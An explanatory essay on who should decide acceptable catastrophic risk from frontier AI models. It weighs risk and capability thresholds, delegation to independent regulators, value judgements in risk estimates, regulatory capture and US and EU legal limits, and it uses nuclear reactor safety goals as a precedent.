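# Who decides how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable: elected officials, technical regulators and developers

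## What a decision about acceptable risk consists of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, tests it before release, partly to find out whether it could help someone do grave harm. Suppose the testers report that release would bring a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, an illustrative figure from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Someone then has to decide whether that increase is acceptable. The testers' data cannot settle that question, and a developer that releases the model without raising it has still accepted the risk.

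The concern here is catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes materially to mass casualties or very large damage. Each law on the subject sets its own numerical thresholds for both. A decision-maker's risk tolerance is how much of this risk they will accept in return for the model's benefits. A cautious legislator and an ambitious chief executive can agree on every figure in a model's test results and still disagree about releasing it because their risk tolerances differ.

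Elected officials have some claim to decide because they answer to the people who would bear the harm, technical regulators because they can employ specialists, and developers because they know their own models best. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable involves at least six separate tasks in practice, and it is hard to weigh these claims against each other if the tasks are treated as one.

### The six decisions

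1. Whether to regulate at all, and what. The legislators of the European Union drew one boundary by computing power. Under their AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties.

2. The tolerable level of risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and individual companies do not, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out.

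3. The burden of proof: who has to show what, and how firmly, before a product may go on sale or must come off it. The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) contains figures that make the stakes plain. Scientists had by then definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer in humans, while some 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animal tests, not all of them well designed. A regulator who must wait for proof in humans can act on the short list only.

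4. The method of estimating. Nobody can measure directly what a trace of a chemical does to a large population, so assessors extrapolate from high doses. An agency can fix in advance which mathematical model they must use for this. If it does not, two competent assessors may start from the same experiment and arrive at different risks.

5. The verdict on one model. The nearest everyday parallel is a licence for a single rocket launch. US practice compares the estimated risk from debris, toxic release and blast together with a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the limit exists before the application arrives.

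6. Emergencies and exceptions. When the sweetener saccharin was about to disappear from American shops on safety grounds, Congress passed special legislation to keep it there.

Saccharin also shows how a choice on one of these points can force a choice on another. Congress had earlier written the Delaney clause, which forbids food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever their benefits. In effect, this set the tolerable level of risk at zero. When the rule applied to saccharin, which many voters wanted, the only way to keep it on the market was to make an exception for it.

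### Estimating a risk and judging it

The 1983 report came out of a decade of similar disputes over saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. Some critics feared that policy preferences were distorting the agencies' science and proposed moving the scientific work to a separate organisation. Congress asked for a study of the idea. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, appointed a committee of toxicologists, lawyers, statisticians and people from industry and labour to carry it out.

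The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. It defined risk assessment as characterising the harm that exposure to a hazard may do. In up to four steps, assessors ask whether a substance causes a given disease, how the incidence of the disease changes with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how many people will fall ill as a result, including how uncertain that estimate is. Risk management is the choice among possible responses. It takes engineering, cost and politics into account, and the committee wrote that it "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" on matters such as the acceptability of risk.

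The committee recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them, but it opposed moving assessment to a separate body. Assessors need to know which questions the decision-makers face, and a separate organisation would answer them more slowly. The move would also not fix what the committee saw as the basic problem, which was sparse and uncertain knowledge. The committee had compared arrangements at four federal agencies and found no clear advantage for any of them, though it acknowledged that such comparisons rest largely on judgement. It instead recommended written assessments that explain why the assessor chose one method of inference over another, independent scientific review of major assessments, and uniform guidelines across the government.

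The distinction remained in use. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) treats the earlier report, by then often called the Red Book, as the first to codify the scheme behind practice at the time.

Most of the six decisions can be readily classed as either risk assessment or risk management. Choosing the method of estimating risk belongs to assessment, though assessors also make policy choices where data are lacking. Setting the tolerable level, the burden of proof and the exceptions belongs to management. The verdict on a particular model needs both. If the limit and the method have already been set, reaching the verdict is close to comparing the estimated risk with the limit. Otherwise, whoever approves the release also decides how much risk is tolerable.

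Regulatory agencies, rather than politicians, did the "management" in the 1983 sense, under mandates from Congress, and often the same agency also did the assessment. The distinction between assessment and management shows which decisions need a value judgement, but not whose values should count.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Many industries use a number to link risk assessment to risk management. Koessler and colleagues call this number a risk threshold, meaning a limit on acceptable estimated risk, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. For AI, a threshold might be that the likelihood of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

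Frontier developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt once a model has it. Koessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this type and that no company appeared to have a clear limit on likelihood and severity. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual practice.

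Capability thresholds are attractive because testers can check what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate a risk. But capability is only a proxy for risk. How much harm a dangerous capability causes also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well prepared their targets are. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers' policies tend to be based on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and to leave out how likely that is. A threshold set this way can be too strict by an amount nobody can determine.

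They propose deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold in three steps. First, someone sets the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to harm and includes estimates along each pathway. Finally, they find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold unless the developer adds safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which testers can then use without re-estimating the whole risk for every model.

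Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The baseline risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, since chances this small can be added. If the authority permits a new model to add another 1 in 10,000 a year, the total may reach 2 in 10,000. If the number of attempts stays at 100, the model may therefore at most double each attempt's chance of success. Testers might compare how far people get with and without the model, and treat a doubling as the limit.

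In general, if *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that each succeeds and *D* the permitted increase, the model may multiply the chance of success by at most 1 + *D*/(*np*). Small changes in these inputs can change the result a lot.

| Attempts a year | Chance of success per attempt | Baseline risk a year | Permitted increase a year | Largest permitted multiple of the chance of success |
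|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 |

The second and fourth rows have the same result for different reasons. In the second, analysts have raised their estimate of the number of would-be attackers, and better intelligence could show whether they are right. In the fourth, the authority has become stricter about the increase in risk it permits. No intelligence report could show that 1 in 100,000 is the correct increase and 1 in 10,000 a mistake, because the figure is a value judgement about how much additional danger people should bear for the sake of what the model offers them. The number of attempts and the chance of success are estimates, and the people who are good at producing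 them have no special standing to decide the permitted increase.

Existing limits support this. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. Real differences in benefits and in the cost of precautions presumably explain some of that range, but the highest limit is 100,000 times the lowest. Dutch nuclear regulators accept an accident with ten deaths at a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year and one with a hundred deaths at 1 in 10 million. The permitted likelihood falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold, so the rule reflects a defensible attitude, not derived from any measurement, that one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

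A limit on the increase in risk, like the one in the example, also means little until whoever sets it fixes the baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the world with today's models in it, or the developer's own previous model. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and five models come out one after another, each adding the full 1 in 10,000 allowed. If each developer measures from the world as it stands just before its own release, all five comply, but the yearly risk rises to 6 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues find that baselines differ between developers, and they warn that the absolute risk could climb across the industry without anyone detecting it.

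A limit's scope, including the period it covers, matters in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on the harm expected within twelve months would fit the business calendar but might leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

### How much weight a risk threshold can bear

The main reason to want risk thresholds is that they are defined in terms of harm to the public, which is what people care about, while capabilities and computing power are only stand-ins for it. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare different dangers. A developer that sets separate capability limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons may unknowingly tolerate many more expected deaths from one than from the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates without a threshold could fix this, but add that such estimates are easy to ignore. A limit set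 in advance commits the developer to act on the estimate and makes it harder to decide, once an expensive model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. A developer that can no longer change the limit has more reason to change its risk estimate, which is easy to do when the estimate involves this much guesswork. They suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. They also suggest having one assessor estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, without either knowing how its estimate will affect the decision. This would probably help, but a regulator that relies on a risk threshold still needs enough expertise to redo the calculations. In return, the regulator does not have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may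 be out of date within a year or two, and can let developers find cheaper ones.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has so many uses that its maker can't foresee them all or be responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the premise but reply that the law already deals with it, because causing a harm is not enough by itself to make someone liable. A threshold could be limited to single events that cause large-scale damage, with no other company between the developer and the harm.

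Agreeing on the number is also difficult, because it involves putting a value on human lives and on the interests of future generations. Their answer, which seems right, is that developers already settle these questions implicitly every time they release a model. A developer that leaves the number unstated still makes the judgement, but people outside the company find it harder to dispute.

The most serious objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, the most important events are rare, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Developers also know what their models can do, while governments know who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then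 rely mainly on the capability thresholds. An estimate above the risk limit could require the developer to tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run more tests, rather than automatically stopping the release. A developer could even keep a capability threshold unchanged despite such an estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits.

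They would give risk thresholds more weight as estimates improve. By April 2026 the estimates had improved only slightly. Ziosi and colleagues describe the modelling of frontier AI risk as nascent. They cite one method, which researchers have applied to nine cyberattack scenarios, and they find no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system.

If a risk limit is meant to "inform, not determine" a decision, power stays with whoever weighs the limit against other considerations instead of moving to whoever set it. In the scheme of Koessler and colleagues, that is usually the developer, unless a regulator holds a veto. Their caution about the risk estimates is reasonable, but as long as it lasts, a public body could set the tolerable level of risk and still have little control over the decision about any one model.

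They firmly hold that regulators are the most legitimate body to set the level of acceptable risk, and that developers should set it only as a second best. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who neither built nor bought it, and a company has weaker incentives than a public authority to count that harm in full. For now, developers largely set their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 0% for consultation on risk tolerance because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or a regulator what level of risk is acceptable.

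This is a persuasive argument against letting developers set the number, but it does less to show that a regulator should set it. Koessler and colleagues compare regulators only with companies, not with legislatures or ministers, who have at least as good a claim to speak for the people at risk. A regulator gets its authority from a legislature that chose to delegate some of its power, and how much of this decision a legislature may properly delegate is a separate dispute.

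## Arguments about what elected officials may hand to experts

A legislature delegates when it transfers a decision to a body that voters do not elect. Legislatures do this routinely, because no parliament can license every medicine or inspect every reactor itself. People disagree about how much a legislature may delegate, and about whether politicians should keep control over the officials who receive the power. Politicians have the least control over an independent regulator, a public body whose individual decisions they cannot direct and whose heads they cannot dismiss at will.

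### Expertise and commitment

A common argument for independent regulators is that specialists make better policy when politicians don't interfere. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* lists this among the rationales for protecting members of US commissions from dismissal. Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, finds the argument insufficient. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he writes that expertise is necessary, but that experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. He seems right. The need for people who can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is a reason to employ them, but letting them make the final decision requires a further argument.

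Tucker takes that further argument from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that policymakers who make each decision afresh can get worse results than those who bind themselves in advance, even if each decision is the best one available at the time. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates it with a river that seldom floods. A government can announce that it will never bail out flood victims, but after a flood, helping them is the decent thing to do. People expect this, so they build on the bank despite the announcement.

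The same thing could happen with a frontier model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority announces it will block any model whose developer has skipped certain safety work. The developer first decides whether to do the work, which would cost it 15. Once the model exists, the authority decides whether to allow its release. Release would earn the developer 50 and give the public benefits worth 100. The expected harm to the public would be 10 if the developer did the work and 60 if it did not.

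| What the developer does | What the authority does | Developer's gain | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the safety work | Allows release | 35 | 90 |
| Skips it | Allows release | 50 | 40 |
| Skips it | Blocks release | 0 | 0 |

Once the less safe model exists, allowing it gives the public 40 and blocking it gives nothing, so a conscientious authority allows it. The developer foresees this and skips the work, so the public gets 40 instead of 90. If the developer knew that the authority could not allow the less safe model, it would do the work, because it would get 35 instead of 0.

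The example depends on release still looking worthwhile at the second step. If the expected harm without the safety work were 120, release would leave the public 20 worse off, and any sensible authority would block it with or without a prior commitment. But an official who counts only half of that harm, because the rest would fall abroad or after the next election, would put it at 60, as before, and allow the release. Officials are probably more likely to make this mistake with rare catastrophes than with most other dangers, since almost every individual release will turn out fine.

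Binding oneself also has a drawback. If the developer fell short through an honest error, an authority that keeps its word gives up 40, much as a strict rule against bailouts leaves blameless flood victims without help.

None of this yet requires an independent regulator, because a legislature could write the rule into a statute. But legislatures make exceptions to their own statutes, as Congress did for saccharin, and a statute detailed enough to bind anyone would go out of date as testing methods changed. Tucker proposes that elected officials set the objective and delegate its pursuit to people who are not competing for short-term popularity and whose professional reputations depend on achieving it. Central banks are the model, and most of the evidence that this approach works comes from them.

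### Tucker's tests applied to frontier AI

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker turned this argument into principles for whether to delegate to an independent agency, how to design the delegation, and what to do about agencies with several missions. Baltensperger (2019), in a review of the book, identifies the need for a credible commitment as the key condition for delegation. Frontier AI plausibly meets that condition, for the reasons above, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

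Tucker wants the legislature to set a goal that people can monitor, since otherwise nobody can tell what the agency committed itself to or whether it delivered. A goal for frontier AI would be easy to state but hard to monitor. Suppose a legislature required the yearly chance of a model contributing materially to a mass-casualty event to stay below 1 in 10,000. A regulator that kept to the limit would have a 99.8% chance of getting through twenty years without such an event, but one that let the risk rise to 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 98% chance. Twenty years without an event would therefore be almost no help in telling which regulator the public had. Inflation figures, by contrast, come out every month. An AI regulator could instead report on things that outsiders can check, such as whether safeguards withstood attempts to break them, but these, like capability thresholds, are only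 proxies for the goal.

Tucker also wants public preferences about the purpose to be broadly settled. Nearly everyone wants to avoid mass casualties, and AI would meet this condition if that were the whole purpose. But a regulator also has to know what the public would give up for a given reduction in risk, and no legislature has stated that for frontier AI. The regulator cannot borrow the figure from another industry, because existing limits differ too widely. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* adds, in its account of Tucker's criteria, that the policy regime should be reasonably stable. Frontier AI does not yet meet this condition, because legislators are still arguing about whether it should have a licensing regime at all.

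Tucker's rule that unelected officials should not make major decisions about distribution or society's values is the hardest to follow. A regulator that blocks a model to prevent its misuse in cyberattacks also keeps it from people who would have used it to repair vulnerable software. If the regulator allows access only for approved users, it has to choose among applicants that may include a hospital, a foreign ally and a small security firm. Requiring expensive tests favours rich developers. Elected officials can make the largest of these choices themselves by setting the tolerable level of risk, but the regulator will still face some of the smaller ones with every application.

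An agency with more than one goal needs a clear order of priority among them. If a legislature told an AI regulator to protect the public and promote innovation without saying which comes first, the regulator would be setting the tolerable risk, even though the legislature would appear to have set it.

Tucker (2023), in a later presentation of *Unelected Power*, sorts policies by whether they satisfy the principles, could satisfy them, or cannot. If a policy cannot satisfy them, political control is "sensible" and delegating to an independent agency creates a legitimacy problem that redesign cannot fix. If a policy could satisfy them but does not yet, delegation creates a problem that better design would fix, while continued political control gives up some welfare. By this test, deciding how much risk from frontier AI is tolerable cannot satisfy the principles, at least while preferences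 remain unsettled. Judging one model against a limit that somebody else has set could satisfy them, if the legislature stated the limit clearly and found something worth monitoring.

Tucker's tests are deliberately demanding. He checked his principles against several theories of democracy and kept the requirements from each, so by his own account the requirements accumulate. A reader who thinks many respectable safety agencies would fail the tests may reasonably conclude that they are too strict. The tests also apply only to agencies insulated from politics. An expert agency under a minister who can overrule it does not have to pass them, but it cannot offer the same commitment.

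### Whether experts can leave values out

Tucker's division of labour depends on separating value judgements from estimates, much as the National Research Council did in 1983. Several writers have argued that the estimates themselves contain value judgements, so a legislature that delegates the estimates also delegates some of the choices about values.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the name trans-science to questions that one can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. He calculated that researchers would need about 8 billion mice to establish with 95% confidence that a dose of 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which one could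 measure directly only by running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

How likely a particular AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe is a question of the same kind, made harder because models change within months. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where their science stopped, and that beyond that point they had no monopoly on judgement. His view is a reason for a regulator not to present its figure for a rare catastrophe as a measurement, but it gives less support to the idea that a politician's figure would be better.

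Philosophers of science have made a different argument, about inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

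The probability of danger at which a model should be withheld depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *C* the loss from withholding a harmless one. Release has the lower expected loss when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is below *C*/(*C* + *H*). If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as withholding a harmless one, this threshold is 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. An evaluator who declares a model "safe" because *p* is 3% has therefore made a judgment, perhaps without noticing, about how *H* compares with *C*.

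Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can just report *p*. He pointed out that a batch of polio vaccine might be good enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict on it could suit every use, though everyone could use the same probability. This arrangement is attractive for a regulator because the evaluators supply *p*, elected officials supply the relative weight of *H* and *C*, and the verdict follows from these.

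Rudner anticipated the reply that experts can simply report probabilities. He argued that announcing a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is sufficient. A careful assessor can respond by reporting a range, or a range with a statement of confidence in it, and can keep adding such qualifications for a long time, though not indefinitely.

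Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) made the problem harder to escape by showing that it arises before anyone calculates a probability. Her main case was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers and had to decide which abnormalities were tumours. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, different teams examined slides from the same experiment and arrived at different counts. Counting borderline cases as tumours raises more false alarms, while excluding them misses more real cancers. The probability that reaches the minister depends on dozens of such judgements, and no one can attach a separate uncertainty to each.

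Evaluators of AI models make similar judgments. They must decide whether a partly correct answer about a pathogen counts as a success, how many days to spend trying to draw out a model's capabilities, and whether a strange result comes from the model or from a fault in the test. Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. By that standard, an evaluator may demand stronger proof of safety because lives are at stake, but she may not report that a model is dangerous just because she wants it stopped.

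Jeffrey seems to be right about the final step and Douglas about the earlier ones. Officials can set the tolerable risk themselves, but any estimate they receive will contain value judgements. They can still require that the recurring judgements be made openly. The 1983 committee's uniform guidelines do something close to this. If a guideline sets in advance how to score a borderline answer, people outside the laboratory can dispute the rule before anyone knows which model it will help. Novel cases will still arise, and the results will then depend partly on which error the evaluator thinks is worse.

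Some judges see this mixture of values and estimates as a reason to distrust independent experts altogether. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the President's power to dismiss regulators, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurring opinion that policymaking by technical experts "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values." He suggested this as one possible reason the early twentieth-century hope for neutral, scientific commissions had faded.

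### Capture

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Frontier AI has many of the conditions that make capture likely. Only a few companies develop it, each has a great deal at stake, and they hold much of the knowledge a regulator needs. A regulator's staff may have come from those companies and may hope to go back. Even without a bribe, an official can adopt the developers' view of what is reasonable because they are the people who can explain the models.

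Stigler's theory was also about politicians, which weakens this as an argument for keeping the decision with elected officials. In his theory, an industry gets favourable rules from political parties in exchange for votes and money. William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case that first protected US regulators from dismissal, illustrates both problems. Politicians put him, a friend of the industry, on the commission that regulated it, and the law then made him hard to remove. Humphrey was a former congressman who joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. According to Gorsuch, his main qualifications appear to have been loyalty to the party in the White House and perhaps his connections with northwestern lumber interests, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

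The majority in the same Supreme Court case added that insulating an agency from the President often just makes it more subservient to Congress. Gorsuch, by contrast, worried that with every agency under the President, a company out of favour might survive an investigation by one regulator and then face a hostile rule from another. A developer's easiest protection in such a system might be good relations with the White House.

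There is little reason to think that politicians are generally harder to capture than regulators, or the reverse. Voters can remove a captured politician, but they seldom vote on AI alone, and a captured regulator may stay for years. Precautions that work against both kinds of capture seem more useful, such as publishing the evidence behind a decision and giving someone outside the body that made it the right to challenge it.

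### Limits in American law

The oldest limit on delegation is that Congress may not give away its power to make laws. But under a test from 1928, the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate very broadly as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. The Court struck down two statutes in 1935 for lacking such a principle, then upheld delegations for decades.

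In a 1980 dispute over workplace limits for benzene, which causes leukaemia, Justice William Rehnquist alone argued that Congress had unconstitutionally left an agency the hard choice of how much safety is worth its cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" and said that Congress need not specify how much of a harm is too much. Germany's constitutional court had allowed similarly general wording for reactor safety in its 1978 Kalkar judgment. Under current US doctrine, Congress could probably tell an AI regulator to prevent "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and let the regulator set the numerical limit. Gorsuch would like the Court to be stricter, so a statute that included the limit would be legally safer.

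In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy that a private company helps to administer, in part because the public agency kept the final say. A private assessor of AI models would therefore be easier to defend in court if it advised a public regulator than if its decisions were binding.

The major questions doctrine limits what agencies can do with old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming an extraordinary power must point to clear authority for it. The FTC, for example, may act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and a lawyer could stretch "unfair" to cover releasing a dangerous model. But a court would probably want much more explicit authority before letting the FTC license frontier AI. A new statute can satisfy the doctrine by expressly allowing the regulator to prohibit a release.

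In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute and to decide for themselves what it means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but courts decide whether the agency has stayed within it. If Congress passed an AI statute covering models that "materially contribute" to mass casualties and added nothing more, judges would settle the meaning of "materially", though they have no particular competence in the matter. If Congress expressly told the regulator to define the term, judges would decide only whether the definition stayed within the power Congress gave.

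The largest recent change is that the President can now dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to limit the grounds for removing them to inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed two commissioners in 2025 without alleging any of these, and one, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests the executive power in one President, that officials who exercise it do so on his behalf, and that he can answer to voters for them only if he can remove them. The FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies.

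In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named nuclear energy and chemical hazards among the subjects that Congress and past presidents had kept at a distance from partisan politics. The majority made no exception for them. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) concludes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now an ordinary executive agency under direct presidential control.

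On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the central bank in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Five justices let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve while she contested her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. The immediate ground was that the President had not given her notice and a chance to respond. The majority also held that protecting the governors from dismissal is constitutional, because the first national banks had enjoyed similar independence. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's 1790 case for a bank whose directors could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Kydland and Prescott formalised nearly the same argument in 1977.

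The same argument can be made for an AI regulator, but such a regulator has no eighteenth-century precedent. If it issued binding rules or blocked releases, it would almost certainly exercise executive power as the majority describes it, and the President could dismiss its heads at will. In the two-step example, the President would in effect decide at the second step. That badly weakens the commitment argument for a federal AI regulator, though the argument from expertise still applies.

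Congress keeps some tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members before a commission can act, and supermajority votes, which on a commission balanced between the parties would require at least one vote from the minority. These tools block action more easily than they cause it. A deadlocked commission keeps a model off the market if release requires its approval, but cannot stop the release if developers may proceed unless it objects.

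Congress can also put the commitment in the statute itself. A President who can dismiss a regulator still cannot repeal a numerical limit, and after *Loper Bright* a court would interpret that limit for itself. Enforcement is the weak point, because the executive largely decides which violations to pursue. Gorsuch also noted that a simple majority can pass a delegation, but taking the power back over a President's veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Legislators who give an AI regulator broad discretion should assume that they are giving it to every future President.

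An office that tested models and reported its findings to Congress, with no power to block anything, might still be allowed leaders who are protected from removal. The majority in *Slaughter* declined to define the bounds of executive power and cited an earlier distinction between bringing lawsuits and powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress. American experts would then have roughly the role Jeffrey wanted for them. No court has ruled on such an office for AI, and its staff might be less secure than its heads, since Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that takes tens of thousands more federal positions outside the usual civil-service protections. The ruling concerns only the federal executive, so a state could still create an independent AI regulator if its constitution allowed one.

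### Limits in European law

The European Union's rules on delegation restrict a body's discretion more than its independence. They go back to *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let bodies set up under private law run a subsidy scheme for imported scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institutions to which the treaty had assigned it.

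Read strictly, this rule would leave EU agencies with little to do beyond giving advice and processing paperwork. The court relaxed it in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling, the practice of selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The court upheld the power even though the agency had to use its judgement to decide whether financial stability was under threat. The legislation set out the conditions for a ban, the agency had to consult other authorities first, each ban was temporary, and judges could review it.

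A European AI agency could probably have a similar power. It could suspend a model for a few months if the model exceeded a stated limit, or if specified evidence of danger appeared and national authorities had not dealt with it. It could not decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept in exchange for faster innovation, because that decision would be close to the policy discretion that *Meroni* forbids.

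The EU has so far avoided the problem by not creating such an agency. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its internal AI Office. *Meroni* does not restrict what the Commission does within its own departments, though the treaties still reserve the "essential elements" of legislation for the Parliament and the member states' ministers. The Commission does not fit either side's standards for who should decide. Its members must by treaty be independent of governments, but it also proposes the EU's laws and promotes its industries, and voters do not directly elect its members.

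## Nuclear power: who set the numbers for tolerable risk

Reactor accidents, like the worst harms from a frontier model, are rare and severe, and they fall mostly on people who had no part in running the technology. Governments have regulated the risk of reactor accidents since the 1950s. The legislatures of the United States and Britain did not set a tolerable level of risk, and appointed experts eventually chose the figures. Germany's parliament did not set a level either, but it reserved the right to decide whether the country should have reactors at all.

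### A standard without a number

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, works under a standard that Congress wrote in 1954 for its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define the phrase. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC's 2025 history, recounts that Congress left the AEC to give the phrase practical meaning. The AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. In 1974 Congress separated the two roles and gave safety to the NRC, whose five members the President nominates and the Senate confirms.

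For the first two decades, regulators could not estimate how much risk they were accepting. They imagined a set of accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required several layers of protection in case one failed. In 1975, the government's Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a way to estimate the risk of a whole plant. The method traces the sequences of failures that lead from an initial fault to an accident and multiplies the probabilities along each sequence.

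Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Both emergency generators fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and in one of every ten of those cases the operators do not restore power before the fuel overheats. This sequence would then damage the core once every 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 per year). Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of to get the plant's core damage frequency.

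In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety objectives more clearly. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside engineers and scientists, produced the first draft of the numbers. The NRC's history describes the committee's choice of criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". The committee still proposed limits on early deaths and on cancer. It also proposed that a plant should spend up to $1 million to avert one delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert one early death.

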